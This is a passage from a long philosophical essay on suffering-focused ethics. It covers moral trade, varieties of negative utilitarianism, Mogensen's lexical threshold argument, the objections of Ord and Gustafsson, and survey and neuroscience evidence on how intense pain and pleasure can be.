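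Both sides can also gain from moral trade, an exchange that each side considers good by its own values. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two groups with equal chances of controlling the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in it. If victory is worth 100 to each group and defeat is worth 0, fighting is worth 50 to each in expectation. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists would still get most of what they value, and each group might get about 60 for certain.

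Such a deal depends on the groups wanting somewhat different things. It can also fail if one side cares mainly about total control. If the value of resources grew with the square of their amount, half would be worth only a quarter as much as all of them, and a 50% chance of everything would be better than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. A bigger difficulty is that each side's share depends on its power. The few people who work on s-risks can't demand much, so they have to look for precautions that require little sacrifice from the other side.

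The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) also argues that repeated dealings give groups with opposing values a reason to cooperate. In its example, two clubs promote rival text editors at a fair, and each thinks the other's editor is harmful. If both help to organize the fair, each gains 10 units by its own standards. If both work only on their own booths, each gains 7.5. If just one club helps, it loses 2.5 and the other gains 20. At a single fair, each club does better by working on its own booth, whatever the other does. But a club that exploits the other this year can expect the same treatment next year. Over ten fairs, each club gains 100 units if both always help, compared with 75 if neither ever does.

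The argument also implies that supporters of space settlement should put more effort into making it humane than into making it likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns against cheating in secret, because being caught once could ruin a group's reputation. But if the other side keeps taking without giving anything back, the group should stop helping until that changes.

These reasons work well in the real world, where nobody has a painless weapon that is sure to work and a failed attack would leave behind terrible suffering and lasting hatred. They work less well against Smart's example, because no one would be left to retaliate or to think badly of suffering reducers after the ruler used the weapon. Smart made a similar point about Popper's principle of resisting tyranny. If the principle rests on the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, it gives no reason against destroying the world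 painlessly, since no one would be left to suffer.

We need a moral reason as well as a strategic one to explain why the ruler would still be wrong. Gloor offers one by dividing morality into two parts, care for others and respect for their goals. Caring for others may mean, above all, preventing suffering. Respecting their goals means not killing people who want to go on living, and giving weight to their hope that humanity will continue. Gloor concludes that people focused on preventing suffering should never increase the risk of extinction, and should try to reduce future suffering in ways that others can accept.

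## Whether happiness can make up for the worst suffering

The exchange rates in the examples so far run from 1 to about 300 million. Suffering might count somewhat more than happiness, say twice or ten times as much, or it might count vastly more. Some people deny that any rate applies to the worst suffering. On the lexical threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. The word "lexical" comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

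The three claims give different verdicts on the earlier example of a surviving future with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering.

| Claim | Exchange rate | Value of the future | Happiness needed to make it better than an empty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts somewhat more | 10 | 90 | More than 10 units |
| Suffering counts vastly more | 1 million | −999,900 | More than 1 million units |
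| Happiness cannot make up for some suffering | None | Worse than empty, if the suffering is of the worst kind | No amount is enough |

### Four kinds of negative utilitarianism

Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* in 2013 to persuade friends in the effective altruism movement to give up such views. He distinguishes four kinds of negative utilitarianism by how much weight they give to happiness.

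- On the absolute kind, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical kind, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- On the lexical threshold kind, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but there is an amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- On the weak kind, suffering counts more than happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh any amount of it.

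Ord imagines a utopia without suffering whose people are about to lose every pleasure except muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view, this loss doesn't matter. On the lexical view, we must cause it if doing so spares one person the prick of a rose thorn, even if that person thinks smelling the rose is worth it. Ord expects people to retreat from both views to a threshold view. In *Against Suffering-Minimization*, nathanhb (2026) similarly objects that the surest way to minimize suffering is to remove the conditions that make anything valuable. nathanhb prefers to treat suffering as a signal that something of value is at stake. But chronic pain can continue for years after it has stopped warning of anything, and this doesn't make it less bad.

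Ord also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. In reply, Knutsson (2016) listed philosophers who had supported it or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Thomas Metzinger. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding adds that many philosophers who reject utilitarianism still think suffering matters more than happiness. Popper, for example, called the fight against suffering a duty but left the promotion of happiness mainly to private initiative. Someone who gives suffering this priority without being a utilitarian can hold any of the three claims and also accept a rule against killing.

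Ord suspects that some people drawn to these views really care about helping whoever is worst off. He suggests a test: would you rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering, or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched? If you would choose the wretched person, your concern is at least partly for the badly off. It's a good test, but it does little to weaken the case for working on s-risks, because the victims of an s-risk would be among the worst off.

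Ord also objects that the weak view may not make sense, because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If we define the units so that one of each has equal moral importance, suffering cannot count more. Knutsson replies that this is as much a problem for people who say the two count equally, since they need a common unit too. Benthamite, who makes short videos about effective altruism, proposes a physical one. A unit of happiness is the amount felt by the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and a unit of suffering is the amount felt by the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. It then makes sense to say that it takes two units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering. But this might only mean that brains can suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, and a classical utilitarian could agree with that.

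### Trade-offs within a life

Ord's main argument uses a different unit, the contribution that happiness or suffering makes to a person's own well-being. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness when they go to the gym, sprint for the bus to reach the theater on time or stay to the end of a film while hungry, and their lives seem to go better for it. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, which leaves each person 5 units better off. Someone with an exchange rate of 10, who counts each unit of suffering as much as 10 units of happiness, has to value each trade at 10 − 50, or −40, and should try to prevent it. Ord calls this the worse-for-everyone argument.

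Knutsson doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness. A healthy person running for a bus may not be suffering, if suffering means having an experience that is worse than neutral as a whole. If the runner is suffering, the run may prevent more suffering later, such as disappointment at missing the play. Vinding similarly says that exercise wards off poor health, good food relieves cravings, and books and music relieve stress and boredom.

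Ozy Brennan defends Ord in *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*. Brennan imagines a friend who would love a certain play but won't find out about it unless you tell her, and who would otherwise spend a pleasant evening at home. If she might have to sprint to get there, Vinding's reasoning implies that you shouldn't tell her. It also implies that someone who would feel only an occasional wistful longing without children shouldn't have them, however much meaning they would bring, because raising them is stressful. Brennan also objects to the idea that people go to the theater to avoid looking like philistines. A reader replied that these cases are less troubling if the concern is frustrated preferences rather than felt suffering, because a person who wants children has a frustrated preference without them, even if they hardly feel it.

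Brennan seems right that relief can't explain every case in which people accept suffering in exchange for happiness. Most of us would put up with a sore thumb for a joy whose absence wouldn't have bothered us, so it is hard to argue that happiness has no value of its own within a life.

The argument is much weaker against the views that matter for s-risks. No plausible threshold for the worst suffering is low enough to include a session at the gym. The person who runs for the bus also gets to see the play, whereas a mind tormented in a simulation gets nothing from the happiness of others. Someone could also accept Ord's trade of 5 units for 10, because it would improve every life, if they counted happiness and suffering equally within each life and gave extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance.

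### From lousy lives to tortured lives

In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) also considers whole lives. He derives the lexical threshold view from five principles, each of which many people would accept. He doesn't endorse the conclusion but wants to know what we would have to give up to avoid it.

Call a life "lousy" if it is just barely not worth living, and "tortured" if it is extremely bad.

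1. **Completeness.** Given any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
3. **Separability.** The ranking of two populations doesn't depend on people who are the same in both.
4. **Torture beats lousiness.** Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
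5. **Bad lives can always outweigh good ones.** However many good lives we add to the world, and however good they are, the addition makes things worse if enough lives not worth living come with them. This is true even if the bad lives are only lousy.

The first half of the proof extends the fourth principle from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose a single tortured life were at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say a million. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life plus a million lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two million lousy lives. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as 10¹⁶ lousy ones. But by the fourth principle, they are worse than any number of lousy lives, so the supposition is false. By completeness, then, one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy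 lives.

By the fifth principle, however many wonderful lives we add to the world, there is some number of lousy lives that would make the whole addition bad if we added them too. A single tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so adding the wonderful lives along with one tortured life also makes the world worse.

This conclusion is about the suffering of a whole life and the well-being of other people. It doesn't settle how much happiness makes up for an hour of agony in an otherwise good life, so Ord's argument about the gym and the theater doesn't affect it.

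Mogensen doubts that our sympathy for those who walk away from Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on a child's misery, shows that we already believe happiness can't make up for the worst suffering, as some people think. We may only object to using the child as a means to everyone else's happiness. When he imagines that the child is in a distant country, suffering from causes unconnected with the city, and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness must be given up.

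### The price of each way out

Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. If we give up separability, the value of new lives could depend on people we can't affect. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to this, saying that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. People who think each additional happy life adds less value than the last have to accept something like this, as in the earlier case of the distant aliens.

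Completeness is easier to give up, since it is plausible that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But giving it up doesn't help much, because the other principles still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be only one in a billion billion of the 10²⁸ future people we should expect, by one estimate that Mogensen cites.

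Someone who rejects the fourth principle will usually accept what philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Anyone who simply adds up well-being is committed to it. If a tortured life counts as −1,000,000 and one almost worth living as −1, ten billion lives of the first kind are better than more than 10¹⁶ of the second. Many people find this very hard to believe, though some specialists say they can't see what is repugnant about it.

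We could avoid both the fourth principle and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by saying that the two populations can't be fully compared. But Mogensen shows that if we drop completeness but keep the other principles, wiping out all sentient life would be no worse than letting it continue, provided the future would contain enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

Rejecting the fifth principle is less familiar. We would have to say that some lives are so good that they can make up for any number of lousy ones. One theory that implies this gives each life two scores, one for deep goods and evils, such as meaning and autonomy, and one for slighter pleasures and pains. The second score matters only when the totals of the first are equal. Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 0), a lousy life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−10, 0). Eleven excellent lives then make up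 for one tortured life, since the total is (1, 0). They also make up for any number of lousy lives. A person who rejects the fifth principle can still say that a tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives, without accepting that happiness can never make up for a tortured life.

Mogensen uses animals to illustrate a drawback of this theory. The US produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and a cod may produce a million or more young, almost all of which soon die. If most of these lives are slightly worse than nothing, the theory implies that a few excellent human lives would outweigh all of them, however many more animals we bred. Some people may welcome that as a reason for optimism about the world, but others will think it gives the animals too little weight.

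An opponent of the lexical threshold view should probably reject the fourth principle. It says that no number of lives at one level can be as bad as some number at another, which is a threshold claim, so someone who finds thresholds absurd should not accept it. The theory with two scores also keeps a threshold. Rejecting the fourth principle means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which is a serious drawback, but it is the only one, and classical utilitarians have always accepted it. Rejecting the fifth principle is better for someone who is certain that no number of lousy lives could be as bad as ten billion lives of agony and still hopes that a great future could be worth some torture.

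Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of accepting the conclusion is that it seems to support extinction. He offers two partial answers. The threshold might be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever live a life that bad. The conclusion is also only about how outcomes rank, not about what we may do, so we could have other strong reasons to preserve humanity.

### A finely graded series of pains

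Ord's objection to thresholds starts with a long list of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which each pain is barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next one down, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. A happy year can surely make up for a pinprick. So unless there is a limit to how much value more happiness can add, enough happy years can make up for a million people in agony. A defender of the threshold has to identify which pain on the list is infinitely worse than the next one down.

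The argument's structure is clearer in a version without happiness. Suppose that making a pain 1% less intense but giving it to ten times as many people always makes things worse. We start with one person in agony and repeat this step 688 times. The pain is now a thousandth as intense, and the number of sufferers is 10⁶⁸⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each step made things worse, these mild pains are together worse than the agony. The argument relies only on our judgments of single steps, so it doesn't matter that nobody has a reliable intuition about so many people.

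Knutsson replies that the threshold needn't be sharp. A man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald, and different orders of suffering may likewise shade into each other. This explains why we can't find where the chain breaks, but it must still break somewhere if the conclusion is to be avoided. If each of the 688 steps made things worse, the conclusion would follow however blurred the line was.

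Knutsson's other reply is that the value of happiness may have a ceiling, like the value of new happy lives on the leveling-off view. If all the happiness in the world can be worth at most 1 million units, it can make up for suffering worth −500,000 but never for suffering worth −2 million. No pain on the list has to be infinitely worse than another, so the defender can accept every step from agony to pinpricks and deny only that the value of happiness can grow without limit.

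This is the best answer to Ord, but it changes the view. With a ceiling of this kind, happiness cannot make up for a large enough total of suffering, whether that total consists of torture or pinpricks. The ceiling also brings back the problem of the distant aliens.

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* frames the same difficulty as a dilemma. If the threshold depends on how intense suffering is, it is better to put a billion people through suffering just below it than one person through suffering just above it. A mugger could make you inflict slightly milder suffering on any number of people by threatening to cause one case of extreme suffering. If the threshold depends on the total amount of suffering, once the world is close to it, preventing one more person from stepping on a Lego brick matters more than the greatest joy for millions. Whether ice cream is worth a small jab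 could also depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

A defender replied below the essay that suffering just short of extreme may feel very different from extreme suffering. The defender argued that we can make a pain less bad again and again without ever reaching the milder kind, just as we can start at 1, subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and never get down to 0.2. The arithmetic is right, since the total never falls below 0.5. But the argument assumes that the steps keep shrinking, and nothing obvious stops a torturer from turning down the heat by a whole degree each time.

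Users of the effective altruism movement's forum debated at length in 2025 whether happiness can "offset" all suffering. Defenders of the threshold pointed out that adding up well-being across people doesn't by itself commit us to measuring it with ordinary numbers, so a utilitarian can consistently hold that no amount of happiness makes up for some suffering. They also proposed that the happiness required grows without limit as suffering approaches the threshold, so that it never jumps suddenly from a modest amount to an infinite one. For instance, if the threshold is at intensity 10 and suffering of intensity s requires s/(1 − s/10) units of happiness, then intensity 5 requires 10 units, intensity 9 requires 90, and intensity 9.99 requires 9,990, while at intensity 10 no amount is enough.

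Critics replied that the view apparently implies that we should replace a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives with lives of suffering just under the threshold if this would shorten 70 years of the worst torture by one hour. The threshold's main defender in that debate admitted to being partly persuaded that the view is mistaken.

The argument was still going on in 2026. One defender compared pain to radiation, in which no number of radio waves can do what a single gamma ray does to an electron, and suggested that the nervous system sorts pain into about five levels of urgency. A critic objected that, for a hand in hot water, five levels would mean four temperatures at which a rise of a few thousandths of a degree mattered more than any length of time spent below that temperature. The comparison with radiation shows that many small things don't always add up to a big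 one, but physics can't settle the disputed question of whether the badness of pain works the same way.

### Bliss, torture and pinpricks

In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson looked for an objection that would not apply equally to classical utilitarianism. In his main case, we choose between two outcomes for the same people. In the first, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else gets a century without pleasure or pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up pains must choose the torture once there are more than a trillion people. Nearly everyone would prefer the first outcome, which is also more equal and contains no torture.

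In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding points out that this case doesn't affect the lexical threshold view, since that view holds that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. He then turns a similar case against classical utilitarianism. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. If the population is large enough, the classical utilitarian has to choose the second outcome, because the tiny pleasures add up to more than the one person's suffering.

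Gustafsson discussed a milder version with tiny pains and pleasures, and replied that people who reject the trade may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes the pleasures outweigh the pains, which is what it should prove. Neither can persuade the other here. But both cases depend on adding up tiny benefits or harms until they outweigh a century of torture. Someone could reject that kind of adding and still think that centuries of bliss for many people can make up for the torture. Vinding's case is therefore a better argument against adding up tiny amounts without limit than for the claim that happiness cannot make up for the worst suffering.

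Gustafsson uses a second thought experiment to challenge people who believe in a threshold. In the first outcome, everyone gets a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone gets a century of pain just short of severe. The lexical view implies that the second outcome is better, however many people there are. Vinding replies that a believer in a sharp threshold could put it between mild discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second outcome is only a century of discomfort. But then no amount of bliss could make up for one brief, genuine pain, which is nearly the same problem as in the rose thorn example. Vinding also replies that the threshold may not be sharp, but this reply has the same weakness here as it had against the graded series.

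### Tiny chances of the worst suffering

If the exchange rate between happiness and suffering is moderate, whether to shift focus from extinction to s-risks depends on facts such as how much happiness to expect and how easily people can reduce suffering. At a rate of a million to one, even a future with a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering is worth no more than an empty one. Preventing suffering then comes first on almost any forecast, unless extinction would itself lead to more suffering.

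If a finite amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, a small enough chance of that suffering has little weight. Suppose it takes a billion units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, and a tortured life counts as one unit of suffering. Removing a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that someone lives such a life is then worth 10⁹ × 10⁻²⁰, or a hundred-billionth of a unit of happiness. On a lexical view that treats every chance of the worst suffering like the suffering itself, removing that chance is worth giving up any amount of happiness. We couldn't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream by taste without first checking that both choices carried exactly the same risk of extreme suffering somewhere.

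Some defenders accept this. They argue that giving each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-billion chance of a lifetime of torture means one victim in expectation, so if we may not accept the victim, we may not accept the chances. In the 2026 forum debate, one defender would rather prevent a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of the worst pain than 10¹⁰⁰ years of certain pain at the next level down. This position is consistent, but it is close to a refutation for anyone who doesn't already hold the view.

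An alternative is to ignore chances below some limit, such as one in a million, but this can miss large combined risks. If two million AI developers each took an independent risk of one in two million, all of them could ignore it, yet the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. We could apply the limit to the combined risk instead, but someone would then have to decide which risks belong together. A limit could also rule out work on s-risks, along with most careers spent on preventing extinction. Mogensen cites several attempts to adapt lexical views to deal with risk, but notes that the difficulty affects his fourth principle as well as his conclusion.

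Even someone who accepts all of this has to compare how many victims different projects would spare before putting s-risks first. People and animals probably suffer beyond the threshold today, and their suffering has the same priority as that of future victims. A project that lowered the chance of an s-risk with 10²⁵ such victims by one in 10²¹ would spare 10,000 of them in expectation. It would take priority over a project that reliably spared 1,000 people the same agony this year, but not over one that reliably spared 20,000. If the 10²⁵ beings would be unhappy but not past the threshold, sparing the 1,000 people would come first.

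## Evidence on how intense suffering and happiness can be

Someone might want a thousand hours of bliss to make up for one hour of agony. They may think agony is a thousand times as intense as bliss and give the two equal weight, or they may think the two are equally intense and give suffering a thousand times as much weight. Research on feelings can help measure intensity and record how much weight people give to suffering, but it can't show how much weight suffering deserves.

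### How people weigh happy and unhappy lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world in which people felt either something like falling in love or something like being tortured. Some participants judged a population of 1,000 in which each person always felt one or the other. On average, they wanted about 76% of the people to be happy before they thought it better for the world to exist than not, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who judged lives that mixed both feelings wanted people to be happy 75% of the time.

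Torture is probably more intense than falling in love, so these answers don't prove that people give suffering extra weight. In another experiment, the researchers told 278 people that the happy and unhappy experiences were both mild and equally intense. The required share of happy people fell to 62%, or about 1.6 for each unhappy person. The most common answer was 51%. Giving suffering extra weight therefore seems to explain part of the asymmetry, at least for mild feelings, but many people showed no asymmetry once the intensities were equal.

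Another experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity of feelings on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), where −1 and +1 were very mild. The last column below gives the exchange rate that each average answer implies if extreme feelings are 100 times as intense as mild ones.

| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Implied exchange rate |
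|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme bliss | Extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Extreme bliss | Mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 | 160 |

The implied rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000. On average, one group accepted a world in which 18% of people suffer extremely and everyone else is mildly content. Another group wanted most people to be in extreme bliss before it would accept mild unhappiness for the rest. Even if extreme feelings are only ten times as intense as mild ones, the rates range from about 0.45 to 16. Participants noticed the difference between "mild" and "extreme" but hardly adjusted for its size, so we can't infer a reliable exchange rate from their answers.

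Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people said how many happy people per unhappy person they would require before pressing a button to create a new world. The average answer was about 100, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

Views about creating a single person are just as unstable. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people how adding one person would change a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. Both scores are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, which suggests that most people don't accept the Asymmetry. But when 101 people in another pilot imagined pressing a button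 on a machine that creates adults, they rated creating a happy person 4.4 and creating an unhappy one 1.4, where 1 meant extremely bad, which looks like strong support for the Asymmetry. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the symmetrical result because he expected answers to depend on which populations people could choose from.

Participants' answers also depended on population size. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that they preferred a happy civilization of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred one billion people to ten billion. For unhappy civilizations, their preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers rose. This fits the leveling-off view of happy lives. However, the median ideal size for a happy civilization was only 1.5 million. Some participants may have worried about overcrowding, although the researchers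 had told them it would not be a problem.

Even if we take an exchange rate of 3 from the first experiment, it only slightly strengthens the case for focusing on s-risks. In the earlier example with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would still be worth as much as cutting suffering by 36%. In a forum discussion, *The psychology of population ethics*, Caviola said that the project mainly aimed to be descriptive and warned against simply accepting lay people's intuitive reactions. A majority can be wrong about ethics, and the average of conflicting answers may not match anyone's view.

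### What people would accept in return for severe pain

People demand much more happiness when the question describes a particular agony. In Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, Tomasik reports a 2015 survey of 99 people recruited online. They were asked to imagine a genie offering them extra years of happy, youthful life in exchange for first burning in gasoline for one minute. About 45% said they would refuse no matter how many years were offered.

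Tomasik acknowledges that some respondents may have suspected a trick or expected to keep their burns. The answer options were also very uneven: one ran from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years, so someone who wanted 20 years had to choose the same answer as someone who wanted longer than the age of the universe.

Even someone who asks for 15 years of happy life in exchange for one minute of burning is asking for about eight million happy minutes. But burning is far more intense than an ordinary happy minute. If it is 10,000 times as intense, the person is giving suffering about 800 times as much weight as happiness. If it is eight million times as intense, they are giving the two equal weight. We can't tell from the survey which of these is the case.

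Caviola and colleagues also describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman (2001) in which 14 people could give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused. The least pleasure anyone would accept in exchange was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. Some participants may have refused because they thought they had no right to hurt a stranger.

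Effective altruists gave similar answers in an informal Facebook poll about how many days of extreme happiness would make up for a day of drowning in lava. The most popular answer was that no number would, according to a questioner in *AMA Tobias Baumann, Center for Reducing Suffering*, an online question-and-answer session. One person who chose that answer later explained that they didn't strongly desire bliss, and that they would probably have answered differently about one minute in lava. These answers are evidence about what motivates people, and someone with no desire for endless bliss could still find it wonderful.

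The same person may also have different exchange rates for different kinds of suffering. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus imagines someone who would want many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, but only one hour in return for a week of depression. Althaus suggests asking a few hundred people about 30 such dilemmas. If those who demand the most in one dilemma also tend to demand the most in the others, it makes sense to speak of a person's general exchange rate.

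Most people who answer these questions have never felt anything like the pain described. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* therefore asks whether torture victims would relive their torture for any amount of good life. Victims would know the pain better, but their memories might mislead them. A person still in agony may be unable to care about future pleasure at all. Choices people make after repeated experience may be more trustworthy than answers about genies, but there are no such choices to study for burning alive, because nobody has experienced it repeatedly.

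### Whether feelings vary by orders of magnitude

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that such extremes are common enough to matter for policy. "Valence" means how good or bad an experience feels. A scale from 0 to 10 can't represent this range, because the worst pain on it can be at most ten times as bad as a pain rated 1.

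Their evidence comes from a 2019 online survey. After removing 13 likely bots, they had responses from 97 people, who described their most intense pains and pleasures and compared the strongest of each with the second strongest. The median estimate was that the strongest was twice as intense, for both pain and pleasure. If each experience in the ranking were also twice as intense as the next, seven steps would span a factor of more than 100, since 2⁷ is 128.

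The steps probably aren't equally large, though. The gap between the two most extreme cases is usually wider than the gaps further down, as with the heights of the tallest people in a city. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore also simulated people whose experiences followed one of two patterns. In the first, intensities followed a bell curve. With the numbers they chose, the two strongest of 100 experiences would average about 7.5 and 7.1, a ratio of only 1.05. The second pattern had many mild experiences and a long tail of very strong ones, and it matched the survey much better. If we trust the ratios people gave, a narrow bell curve is unlikely, but this doesn't establish how long the tail is.

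The ratios may be unreliable. People who say "twice as bad" may just mean "much worse". Of the 77 people whose answers about pain passed the other checks, 12 gave their second most intense pain a higher score than their most intense one. The sample was small, and everyone in it had to have a master's qualification.

The survey gives a good reason to doubt scores near the top of the usual scale. The median score was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, a ratio of 1.2, but the median ratio people stated was 2. People may use the scale evenly up to about 8 and then fit a wide range of feelings into the last two points.

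Some pain specialists also describe very wide ranges. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself, judged that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. One counterargument is that strong feelings may use a lot of energy, so evolution should have made them only as strong as needed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many causes of pain can occur together, and that a nervous system able to register them all would need a large reserve of intensity for rare cases.

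A wide range of intensity supports a focus on the worst suffering. If one in a hundred suffering beings suffers 1,000 times as intensely as each of the rest, that 1% accounts for about 91% of the suffering. A wide range isn't by itself a reason to focus on suffering over happiness, since the survey found the same median ratio for both.

### Newer ways to measure pain

Researchers have recently looked for measures, such as money, that don't depend on how people use a 0–10 scale. In three randomized experiments, a team led by Lancaster University gave 330 adults mild electric or heat pain and asked how much payment they would want to go through it again. In one experiment, according to New Atlas, some participants received an anesthetic cream and others a placebo. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* reports that the payments were a more accurate and comparable measure of pain than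 standard scales. But a hundred dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and nobody can ethically inflict agony to test the method.

Another option is a scale with unevenly spaced labels. The 2025 paper *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* used one that places barely detectable pain at 0.014, weak pain at 0.061, strong pain at 0.354 and the most intense sensation imaginable at 1. Unlike the usual scale, it seems to show how many times as intense one pain is as another. If so, the most intense sensation imaginable is about 71 times as intense as barely detectable pain, not far below the factor of 100 that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose. But the top of the scale is limited to what people can imagine.

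*Universal Suffering Units (USU)* (2026), a preprint from June, proposes a unit for adding up different harms. It raises the intensity of each harm, from 0 to 10, to a power *p* and multiplies the result by how long the harm lasts. An attack of kidney stone pain counts as 1 unit and a stubbed toe as about 0.01. If *p* is 1, an hour of pain at level 10 is as bad as 10 hours at level 1, but if *p* is 3, it is as bad as 1,000 hours. Researchers could estimate *p* from people's choices, but using that estimate to set priorities is a moral decision. Anyone who accepts the lexical threshold view would reject the method for the worst pains.

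Ambitious Impact, which helps start charities, ran into this problem when it compared ways to help animals. It estimated that excruciating pain is 48 times as intense as "hurtful" pain, which a person notices most of the time. By that estimate, 20 minutes of severe burning is as bad as 16 hours of hurtful pain. A critic replied that practically everyone would choose the 16 hours. In April 2026, Ambitious Impact decided to rely mainly on separate figures for each level of pain because it was so unsure how to convert between them.

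### Why the worst pains may be stronger than the best pleasures

Carl Shulman gives an evolutionary explanation for why the pleasure of orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury. Such an injury can deprive an animal of all its future offspring in a few seconds, while no meal or mating can add nearly as many. If an animal can expect ten more offspring and a mating adds one, avoiding a fatal bite preserves as many offspring as ten matings would add. Natural selection should therefore favor animals that feel a stronger urge to avoid the bite than to mate.

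The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the asymmetry is. Pain has to be strong enough to override an animal's other motives, but any agony beyond that may not help it survive. It also isn't obvious why animals need pain at all. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, adding the same amount to every reward usually leaves the program's best choices unchanged. Rewards of −10, 0 and 5 lead to the same choices as rewards of 10, 20 and 25, provided the program can't end its task early. This suggests that a mind might be able to function with only degrees of pleasure. Tomasik considers that possibility in Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* but says he remains very confused about why animals feel both.

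### Whether engineered minds would share the asymmetry

Even if human pain can be far stronger than human pleasure, the same need not be true of minds designed by people or AI systems. In a 2012 blog post, Shulman argued that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. The human asymmetry reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce, which an engineer could ignore. Without a known physical reason why pain should take less energy, the simplest guess is that both take the same amount. Engineers could also create pleasures much more intense than any human has felt.

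The expected balance of happiness and suffering depends heavily on how much of each a joule can produce. Suppose a civilization spends 99% of the energy it uses for minds on happy minds and 1% on suffering ones. If a joule produced 100 times as much pain as pleasure, there would be slightly more suffering than happiness. If pain and pleasure took equal energy, there would be 99 times as much happiness as suffering. But that would also let a careless or cruel engineer create pains far beyond those of any animal.

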